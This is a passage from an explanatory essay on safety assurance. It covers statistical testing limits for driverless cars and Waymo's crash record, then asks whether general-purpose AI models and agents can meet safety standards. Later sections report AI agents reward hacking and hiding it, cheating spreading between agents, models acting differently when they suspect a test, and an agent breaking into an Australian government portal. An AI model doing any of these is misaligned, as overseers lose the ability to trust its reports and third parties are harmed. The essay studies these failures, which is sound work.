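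Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible shortcuts. The first is to fix bugs as they appear, plot how the failure rate falls and extend the curve. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

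The other shortcut, N-version programming, assumes that separately written versions of a program fail independently. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would probably not reveal it. Engineers who took the lack of joint failures in the test as proof of independence could claim a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Testing works better for systems that rarely have to act. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, a system that receives one input a month could reach the same target in 16 days if each input takes a tenth of a second to test. A network that processes ten camera images a second would take more than a million years.

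Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini made a similar argument in 1993 and returned to it in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), where they found that the basic limits remained. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt then is whether the simulation and the program that checks the results are correct. They also pointed out that following good practice doesn't prove a failure rate, and that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what rate they could claim by following it. They never proposed a fixed limit to what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is practical.

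According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating software at level 4, its strictest level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate this way.

### Changing conditions and changing software

The rule of three assumes that the system stays the same and that people use it as they did in the test. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's summary of the RAND argument, which assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". In a fleet of driverless cars, both the system and the way people use it soon change.

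Even a change of season alters the conditions. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives the example of cars that gather evidence in autumn and winter and then drive in spring and summer. They meet different hazards, so an assessor can't treat the winter miles as equally good evidence about driving in June. Engineers also learn less from miles driven in similar conditions than from the same number driven in varied ones. If 100 cars drive the same dry streets every day, they repeat much the same test. Salako and Zhao found cases in which a growing record without failures should eventually make an assessor less confident, because the tests were not independent and the assessor had too little reason to trust the system at the start.

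Software updates are a harder problem because, strictly, miles driven with the old software are evidence only about the old software. Waymo's driverless cars had covered 170.7 million miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026 they had covered 271.3 million, an increase of roughly 17 million miles a month. If Waymo replaced its software every month, each version would have only 17 million miles of evidence. Even with no deaths, that would support a claim of at most 18 deaths per 100 million miles, about 16 times the human rate in the RAND report. At that pace, Waymo would have to go about 16 months without an update to collect 275 million miles on one version.

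Most updates change only part of the software, so discarding all evidence from earlier versions would be too strict. But engineers can't assume that a small change has a small effect. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a new method of predicting other road users' intentions, and a network retrained with only its random seed changed can behave differently in unfamiliar conditions. A correction can also introduce a new fault, so a company has to choose between fixing a known problem quickly and keeping a version with a known record.

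Seventeen million miles is still enough to measure how often common events happen. Human drivers would have about 64 injury crashes over that distance, at the rate Waymo uses for comparison. If a new version had injury crashes as often as human drivers do, the data would show it within weeks, but a slight increase in the risk of death could go unnoticed for years.

### Adding prior knowledge

The rule of three uses only the test result. Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor combine that result with other evidence, such as checks of the safety subsystems. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops the method for driverless cars, including cars that have had a few failures.

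The assessor begins with a limited statement of belief: a probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The method then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates that fits this statement. After n miles without a failure, the assessor can be at least this confident that the rate is no higher than a limit p:

confidence = θe^(−εn) / ( θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn) )

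The table sets p at the RAND report's human death rate and ε at a tenth of it.

| Confidence before driving that the cars meet the goal | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence that they are no worse than people |
|---|---|
| 50% | 300 million |
| 80% | 160 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

An assessor who starts out 90 percent confident needs little more than a quarter of the miles in the RAND calculation, while one who starts at 50 percent needs more. The reduction therefore depends on whether anyone can justify starting at 90 percent. Littlewood and Strigini found little hard evidence of how well recommended development practices work even for ordinary software, and people have less experience with learned components.

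Assessors can use the same approach to reuse evidence after a change. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* lets them count earlier miles and collect fewer new ones if they have good reason to think the new conditions are no more dangerous than the old ones. That judgment is the weak point, since engineers presumably also believed that the update that caused the school-bus failures made nothing worse.

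The records also have to be detailed enough. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that decides whether to intervene in a car's driving. If the log records failures but doesn't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers, an assessor can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion even while trying to be cautious. False alarms are also hard to count, because once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. Engineers have to simulate it.

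Salako and Muhammad also describe a proposal to release vehicles in stages, starting with a small fleet and adding cars as it accumulates miles without incident. This limits how many people an unsafe system can hurt while the company is still learning about it, but the company might have to return to an earlier stage after an update.

### Testing scenarios instead of miles

Most miles are uneventful, so developers can save time by testing the dangerous situations directly. If scenario s occurs f(s) times an hour and the car causes harm in a fraction h(s) of those cases, the overall rate of harm is

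harm per hour = Σ f(s) × h(s)

Suppose a car encounters a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van once in 1,000 hours. If the car passes 3,000 simulated versions of this scenario without a collision, the rule of three limits h to one in 1,000. The scenario then contributes at most one collision in a million hours. To show the same limit on the road, the company would need 3 million hours of driving without such a collision.

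The gain is large, but the calculation works only if the simulated pedestrians behave like real ones and the estimate of f is right. It also includes only the listed scenarios, so scenario tests are good evidence about known hazards but only weakly support a claim about total risk. Salako and Muhammad cite researchers who want a stronger statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing, how much risk remains and how far to trust the simulator.

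Simulated tests suit frequent updates because a developer can rerun them all on every new version. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver. Such a study can support a claim about deaths long before the fleet has driven enough miles to measure its death rate, though it covers only the kinds of crash that human drivers have.

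### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can authorise planned updates in advance. Since a change in the law in December 2022, a manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for a device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

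For example, the manufacturer of software that finds eye disease in photographs might plan to retrain it for new types of camera. The plan could require each new version to reach a stated accuracy on every camera type before release. The manufacturer has to commit to the test before seeing the result, so it can't pick a measure on which the new version happens to do well. A change outside the plan, such as looking for a different disease, would need a new review.

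A plan of this kind replaces old evidence with a fresh test of each version. This is practical for a diagnostic tool, where a few thousand labelled cases can measure an error rate of several percent. It would not help with a limit of one failure in a billion hours, because no manufacturer could repeat the long test needed to verify that limit after every update. If developers keep adjusting a model until it passes on the same test images, a pass also becomes weaker evidence of how the model will perform on new patients.

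### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has published the strongest field record for any driverless car. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, mainly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
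|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports that federal rules require, regardless of fault. For human drivers, it uses police records and estimates of the distance driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. It weights the human data toward the areas where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes. People don't report about 32 percent of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be about 74 percent lower.

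The size of the reduction depends heavily on the human benchmark in each city. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes in San Francisco and 65 percent fewer in Los Angeles. Its own crash rates in the two cities are similar (0.67 and 0.86), but the human rates it compares them with are 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles.

Its cars do best at junctions, where they had 15 injury crashes against the 404 expected for human drivers. The advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes, where they had 88 against an expected 169. A cautious driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over being hit from behind.

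The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, checked Waymo's record by another method. For *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read descriptions of individual crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 68 percent fewer of these reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

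The two injury percentages almost match, even though they come from very different crash rates. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.49 injury crashes per million miles, less than half of Waymo's benchmark, and Waymo's own rate at 0.28. They studied an earlier period, didn't add unreported human crashes, and left out minor Waymo crashes, such as one in which someone complains of pain but leaves the scene. Finding nearly the same reduction with such different methods is good evidence that the reduction is real.

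An insurance comparison used a harder benchmark, people driving recent models with modern safety features. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92 percent fewer than human drivers overall, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*. The insurer Swiss Re did the comparison together with Waymo. Teoh and colleagues worked separately but still relied on Waymo for its mileage, because no US rule requires companies to publish it.

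Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. In almost half of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues compared with those of human drivers, the Waymo car was empty. This can't explain the fall in airbag deployments, since Waymo's airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo combines all its software versions in one figure, so we can't tell from the record whether the current version is as safe as the average. The reduction in injury crashes has at least been stable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier Waymo study found 80 percent fewer injury crashes over its first 7.1 million miles. Software updates could have worsened the average since then, but apparently none did so for long.

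### What the record can't show about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too small. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving one of its cars, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million in the RAND calculation.

The RAND figure covers all US roads, and city streets are different. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over the distance Waymo has driven. With so few expected, one or two crashes could change the conclusion, including ones where another driver hit a stopped Waymo car. Waymo's record on crashes causing serious injury or death gives some reassurance, with about 3 compared with the 58 expected from its benchmark. But a system could avoid most serious crashes and still have a rare fault that is usually fatal.

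### One incident in 10,000 hours

The planned Chinese-led standard on AI in cars would set a maximum failure rate of one incident per 10,000 operating hours, according to the researcher Li Bo in *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg*.

That is a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, ten times the highest that IEC 61508 allows at level 1, its least demanding level, but the comparison is misleading because the two rates count different events. An integrity level limits the dangerous failures of one safety function, while Li's figure covers incidents for the whole automated-driving system, and he doesn't define an incident. The two counts can differ because a car can have an incident when every part is working as designed, and a safety function can fail without causing an incident if the road is empty.

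At an average of 25 miles per hour, 10,000 hours is 250,000 miles, so the target allows four incidents per million miles. How strict that is depends heavily on the definition of an incident.

| If an "incident" is | Target | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crash that people would report to the police (IIHS figures) | 4 | 4.06 | 1.28 |
| A crash with any reported injury (Waymo's figures) | 4 | 3.77 | 0.67 |
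| A crash with serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 4 | 0.21 | 0.01 |

If an incident means a reportable crash, a car that met the target would crash about as often as an average American city driver. If it means a serious injury, the target would permit about 19 times the human rate. If it includes every time the software stops driving and hands control to a backup, the target would be very strict.

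A company could at least test the target. By the rule of three, 30,000 hours without an incident would be enough, and 100 cars could drive that in less than two weeks. If engineers divided the allowance equally among ten subsystems, each could cause one incident in 100,000 hours, and the same fleet would need about four months to check one subsystem. A company could repeat tests of that length for major updates. The committee could make the target useful by defining an incident and adding a much lower limit for serious harm. Companies would need other evidence to show that they meet the lower limit.

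### Is a better average enough?

Many supporters of driverless cars think a record like Waymo's should settle whether the cars are safe enough. Smart Cities Dive reports that Jonathan Adkins, who leads the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), a group of US state road-safety offices, wants people to judge the technology by data from millions of miles rather than by one viral video. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*, he objects that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. Waymo estimates that human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes than its cars did over the same distance.

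Teoh and colleagues confirmed the lower crash rate but warn that it doesn't make a driverless car "safe". The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a car can crash less often than average and still more often than a careful driver. Waymo uses a separate safety case to decide whether a version is ready for release, and treats the crash-rate comparison as a check afterwards.

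An average crash rate can also hide a fault that the company knows about and could fix. Waymo reported no collisions from the fault that made its cars illegally pass school buses and led to its 2025 recall, so the fault did not raise its crash rate. If a fault like that killed one child every 300 million miles, it would add about 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles. That is far too few to detect in the fleet's record so far, but an engineer reading the traffic citations could find the fault in a week.

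Safety law in some countries already deals with this case. The English duty to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" still applies when a product is safer than its competitors. Aviation regulators similarly grounded the Boeing 737 Max in 2019 after two crashes, although flying was still much safer than driving. A good record is a strong reason to let robotaxis operate, but not to leave in place a known fault that can be corrected.

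It is harder to decide what to do while the company works on the correction. Taking the cars off the road sends some passengers back to human drivers, and by Waymo's figures, each million miles of city driving that shifts to humans adds about three injury crashes. A regulator could weigh those extra crashes against the danger of the fault. But the published comparison covers only surface streets, so California couldn't use it this way when it barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026.

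## Can general-purpose models and agents be held to a safety standard?

Assessors can apply a safety standard to a product that contains a general-purpose model if the maker states the product's intended use, but not to the model alone, because a model that will attempt any task has no particular use to analyse. Test results are also weaker evidence for these models than for a pedestrian detector, since some models cheat on tests and some behave differently when they detect signs of being tested.

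### Why a standard needs an intended purpose

A product's intended purpose is the use its maker sells it for, and assessors judge the product against that use. Engineers could assign level 2 to the rotating blade's safety function because they knew who would lift the cover, how often, and how badly the blade could injure a hand.

People use a general-purpose model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, to write letters, summarise contracts and check drug doses. If the model misplaces a decimal point, the result could be a typo in a letter or a patient's death from a wrong dose. Engineers can't rate the severity of the error until they know the task, so they can't give the model an integrity level.

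The operational design domain is just as hard to define. A developer can forbid some uses in its terms of service, but otherwise the domain is whatever people type. A car can at least check for fog, but a chatbot may be unable to tell a nurse's question about a real patient from a student's exam question, because the words can be identical.

General-purpose use also weakens test coverage. Scenario tests give a rate of harm only if engineers know how often each scenario occurs. For a general-purpose model, those frequencies depend on what millions of users do, and they change whenever users find a new use. If a model answers 95 percent of medical exam questions correctly, its developer still can't convert that figure into injuries per year.

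### When the model acts through tools

An agent is a model connected to software tools that let it run programs, search the web or send messages over many steps. Its commands can take effect immediately, whereas a chatbot's answer normally has no effect until a person reads it.

The number of things to test also grows. An agent with 30 tools can use them in about 590 trillion sequences over a ten-step job. At a million tests a second, trying each sequence once would take about 19 years, even if the agent's input to each tool never varied.

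Hazard analysis can avoid some of this if engineers start from dangerous actions, as STPA analysts do. Deleting shared files, paying out money and entering someone else's computer are hazardous whatever the task. Conventional software outside the model can block some of these actions, for example by refusing any payment above a limit. Engineers can assure this software in the same way as the factory robot's separate stop, which it resembles. Such software is less useful when the same action is right in one job and wrong in another, such as deleting a file, which the user may have asked for.

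### Reward hacking

In reward hacking, a model earns the score without doing the task. Developers train and test many agents with automatic checks, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, and an agent can sometimes satisfy the check by exploiting a flaw in it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model examined for this behaviour attempted it, and that the models did not reliably disclose it.

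Cheating can make a test result badly wrong. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and checked how they reached their answers. The average pass rate was 41.5 percent, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. An assessor who saw only the first figure would have overestimated the models' ability by more than half.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The security company keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports Gray Swan's figures for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

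| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models differ so much that an assessor can't rely on a developer's reputation. The low rates suggest that developers can reduce cheating a great deal. But 0.8 percent is still eight runs in a thousand, and some cheating does damage. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

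Cheating rates also depend on the scenarios. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative post on the forum LessWrong, reports a different benchmark on which Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 percent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 percent. Gray Swan found no difference between the two models. A standard that set a maximum cheating rate would therefore also have to specify the test.

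### Cheating that spreads between agents

Companies increasingly run agents in teams that share their work, and testing a single agent can miss what happens in a team. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments run in November 2026 with six advanced commercial models and about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty and correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

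Seven percent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's code, labelled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94 percent cheated too, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

In the first round, before the teams had any work to copy, 33 percent of agents cheated. Vaid traced this cheating to one sentence in their instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

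An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw them still cheated. The agents may have learned a working method from the rejected code, even though it was marked as rejected. A runtime monitor that blocks a bad output could therefore leave an example for the next agent to follow, unless developers also keep that output out of the shared record.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents kept the overall cheating rate to 12 percent after three rounds, compared with 30 percent without warnings.

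Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose a company has three agents do the same job and compares their results, so that a cheat gets through only if all three cheat. If each cheated independently 7 percent of the time, all three would cheat on about one job in 2,900. If the second and third agents could see the first one's accepted work and each copied its cheat 94 percent of the time, all three would cheat on about one job in 16.

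The results don't apply equally to every model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study can't show how often cheating starts or spreads in ordinary work. In the networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. The experiments do show that an assessor should test agents in the arrangement a company will use.

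### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a brake, which performs the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, a language model may recognise a test from its wording or from details that seem artificial. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. If the model then behaves differently, passing the test may not predict its behaviour in use.

AISI published its latest findings in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* on 2 December 2026. In 96 percent of runs in a test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). Considering the question does not mean the model concluded that it was being tested, and even that conclusion would not prove that it changed its behavior.

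Models can often tell a simulation from real use if someone asks. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company, and tests of whether the model can distinguish them from real use. In later tests of this kind, AISI found that all the models could do so reliably when prompted.

The effect on behaviour is less clear. In peralice's test, telling Fable 5.2 that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. The same sentence barely changed the previous version's rate, from 57 to 53 percent. An assessor who tested Fable 5.2 only with that sentence would have found about a fifth of the cheating that occurred without it.

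*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction. All six models responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in comparable real work. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference unless it was also told what the test was measuring, and a wrong description pushed its results the other way. A model may therefore fail a safety test because it has misunderstood what the test measures.

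The direction matters for a safety claim. Suppose a model recognises a fraction a of tests and never fails those, but fails at rate u when it doesn't suspect a test. The rate that testers observe is

t = (1 − a) × u

If the model recognises 90 percent of tests and passes all of those, but fails in 10 percent of other cases, testers will observe a failure rate of 1 percent. The failure rate in real use would be 10 percent if the model never suspected a test there, and lower if it often did. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 1 percent more precisely but wouldn't correct the error.

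Developers don't yet publish enough to fill in such a formula. Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, awareness of being tested appeared to shape one of the model's choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company said little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction.

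Car regulators have dealt with a related problem. In 2015, US authorities found that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during official tests. Europe later added emissions tests on public roads. Assessors could likewise compare a model's test results with records of its real work, as Hsu and Arnesen did. However, investigators could find Volkswagen's rule for detecting tests in the software because engineers had written it, whereas nobody writes down how a model recognises a test.

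### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into an Australian government website. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls it the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. The dates below come from documents the government released to parliament, as reported in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

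| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaches a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past training and test runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that the agency in charge uses for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email |
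| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian government body, then broke into the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it handled the response.

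The duty in a product safety standard that best fits the breach itself is to analyze hazards before operation and provide a safety function for each serious one. An analyst would have had to ask what an agent with internet access might do if it couldn't answer its question from the public data. The analyst would then have had reason to require limits on the agent's access, enforced outside the model, and an alarm after the first failed attempt. OpenAI instead found the breach about eight weeks later by searching old records.

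A second duty, incident reporting, is relevant to the delay. Article 73 of the EU AI Act generally requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. If the 15 days had started on 12 August, they would have ended two weeks before OpenAI's email.

Neither duty clearly applied to OpenAI. The breach happened outside the EU, an internal research agent may not be a high-risk system, and a breach that exposed no personal data may not count as serious. Product standards also focus on products that people buy or use, and OpenAI had not released this agent. The Tempe car was also still in development. Australia's government plans to introduce a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

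### Certifying the application

Regulators could certify the products built on general-purpose models rather than the models themselves. Medical and aviation regulators already work this way, approving a device or an aircraft function for a stated use.

A few such products exist. In 2025, a German company obtained European medical-device certification for Prof. Valmed, a tool that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from curated medical sources. Carmakers have mostly kept language models away from safety functions. When Tesla added the chatbot Grok to its cars in July 2025, drivers could talk to it, but it could not issue commands to the car. Approving a language model for use in a cockpit would be harder, because developers usually train these models partly by methods that the first issue of the draft aviation standard does not cover, and EASA's June 2026 concept paper is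 only proposed guidance.

The main argument for assessing each use of a model separately is that engineers can then apply a safety standard to it. Once a company sells a model as a tool for checking insulin doses, engineers can list the hazards, set a tolerable error rate, collect test cases from the relevant patients, and use conventional software to enforce a fixed maximum dose. Separate assessments also allow for the possibility that the same model might be good enough for drafting discharge letters but not for setting doses.

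A product's maker often can't inspect the model it has bought. ISO/PAS 8800 calls for engineers to trace safety requirements to the training data, which a hospital supplier cannot do if the model's developer keeps those data secret. The supplier also has to either specify a fixed version of the model in its contract or learn of every update and repeat the tests.

Certification also doesn't cover uses that nobody has declared. A patient who asks a general chatbot about chest pain is using it for medicine, even if its developer never sold it for that. No application certificate would have covered the Medicare breach, because OpenAI was not selling the agent for any application. Separate assessments can also miss errors that products share. If a hospital's dosing tool and the pharmacy's checking tool run on the same model, both could pass their assessments and still make the same mistake.

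### Placing duties on the developer

The other way is to regulate the company that trains the model. The EU's AI Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, with stricter ones for the most capable, which it treats as possible sources of systemic risk (harm on a large scale). Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. Daws (2026), in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, reported that, as enforcement approached, OpenAI had explained how its safety work matches the Code.

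Developers that follow the Code write a safety framework explaining how they will assess and control risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the Code's eighth commitment, which concerns who inside the company is responsible. Developers must assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk. Investigators of the Tempe crash found that Uber had no safety division beforehand, a failing that a comparable duty would have addressed.

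Some of these documents resemble safety cases. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues in a series of numbered claims that the company's models are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm. One claim is that expected harm from known misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) is low. The report also lists weaknesses in the argument, much as a safety case records defeaters. One weakness is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

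The strongest reason for regulating developers is that only they can inspect the training, test the model before anyone else uses it, and correct a fault in every product built on it at once. Duties on developers can also cover internal use, where the Medicare breach began. Anthropic's report covers harm from both internal and external use.

The results are much less exact than an integrity level. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, because recent incidents had made it less certain. It was right to revise the claim in light of experience, as UL 4600 expects. But Anthropic gave no number for either term, so an outsider can't calculate how much the estimate rose or check it against a tolerable level. Anthropic also set the policy under which it judged its own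 model, whereas IEC 61508 calls for an independent assessor.

Developer duties also fail to cover most ordinary harm. A model that misreads one insulin dose in 10,000 could injure many people without creating what the AI Act calls a systemic risk. A hospital supplier could not use the Code to determine whether that error rate is acceptable.

Developers of general-purpose models and the companies that build on them therefore need to exchange information. ISO 26262 has a method for parts whose final use is unknown, called "safety element out of context". A chip maker doesn't know which cars will contain its processor, so it assumes a set of safety requirements, designs the chip to meet them and lists the assumptions. Each carmaker then checks whether those assumptions hold in its car. The AI Act goes some way towards this by requiring developers of general-purpose models to describe the models'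 capabilities and limits to companies that build on them.

A model developer could go further by stating which versions it tested, which tasks and tools it used, how often each version cheated, and how it will announce changes. A hospital supplier could use this to plan its own tests, but it would still have to measure the error rate for insulin doses itself. The chip maker has an easier job because it can specify what a processor should do with every instruction, while no developer can do the same for a model that accepts any request.
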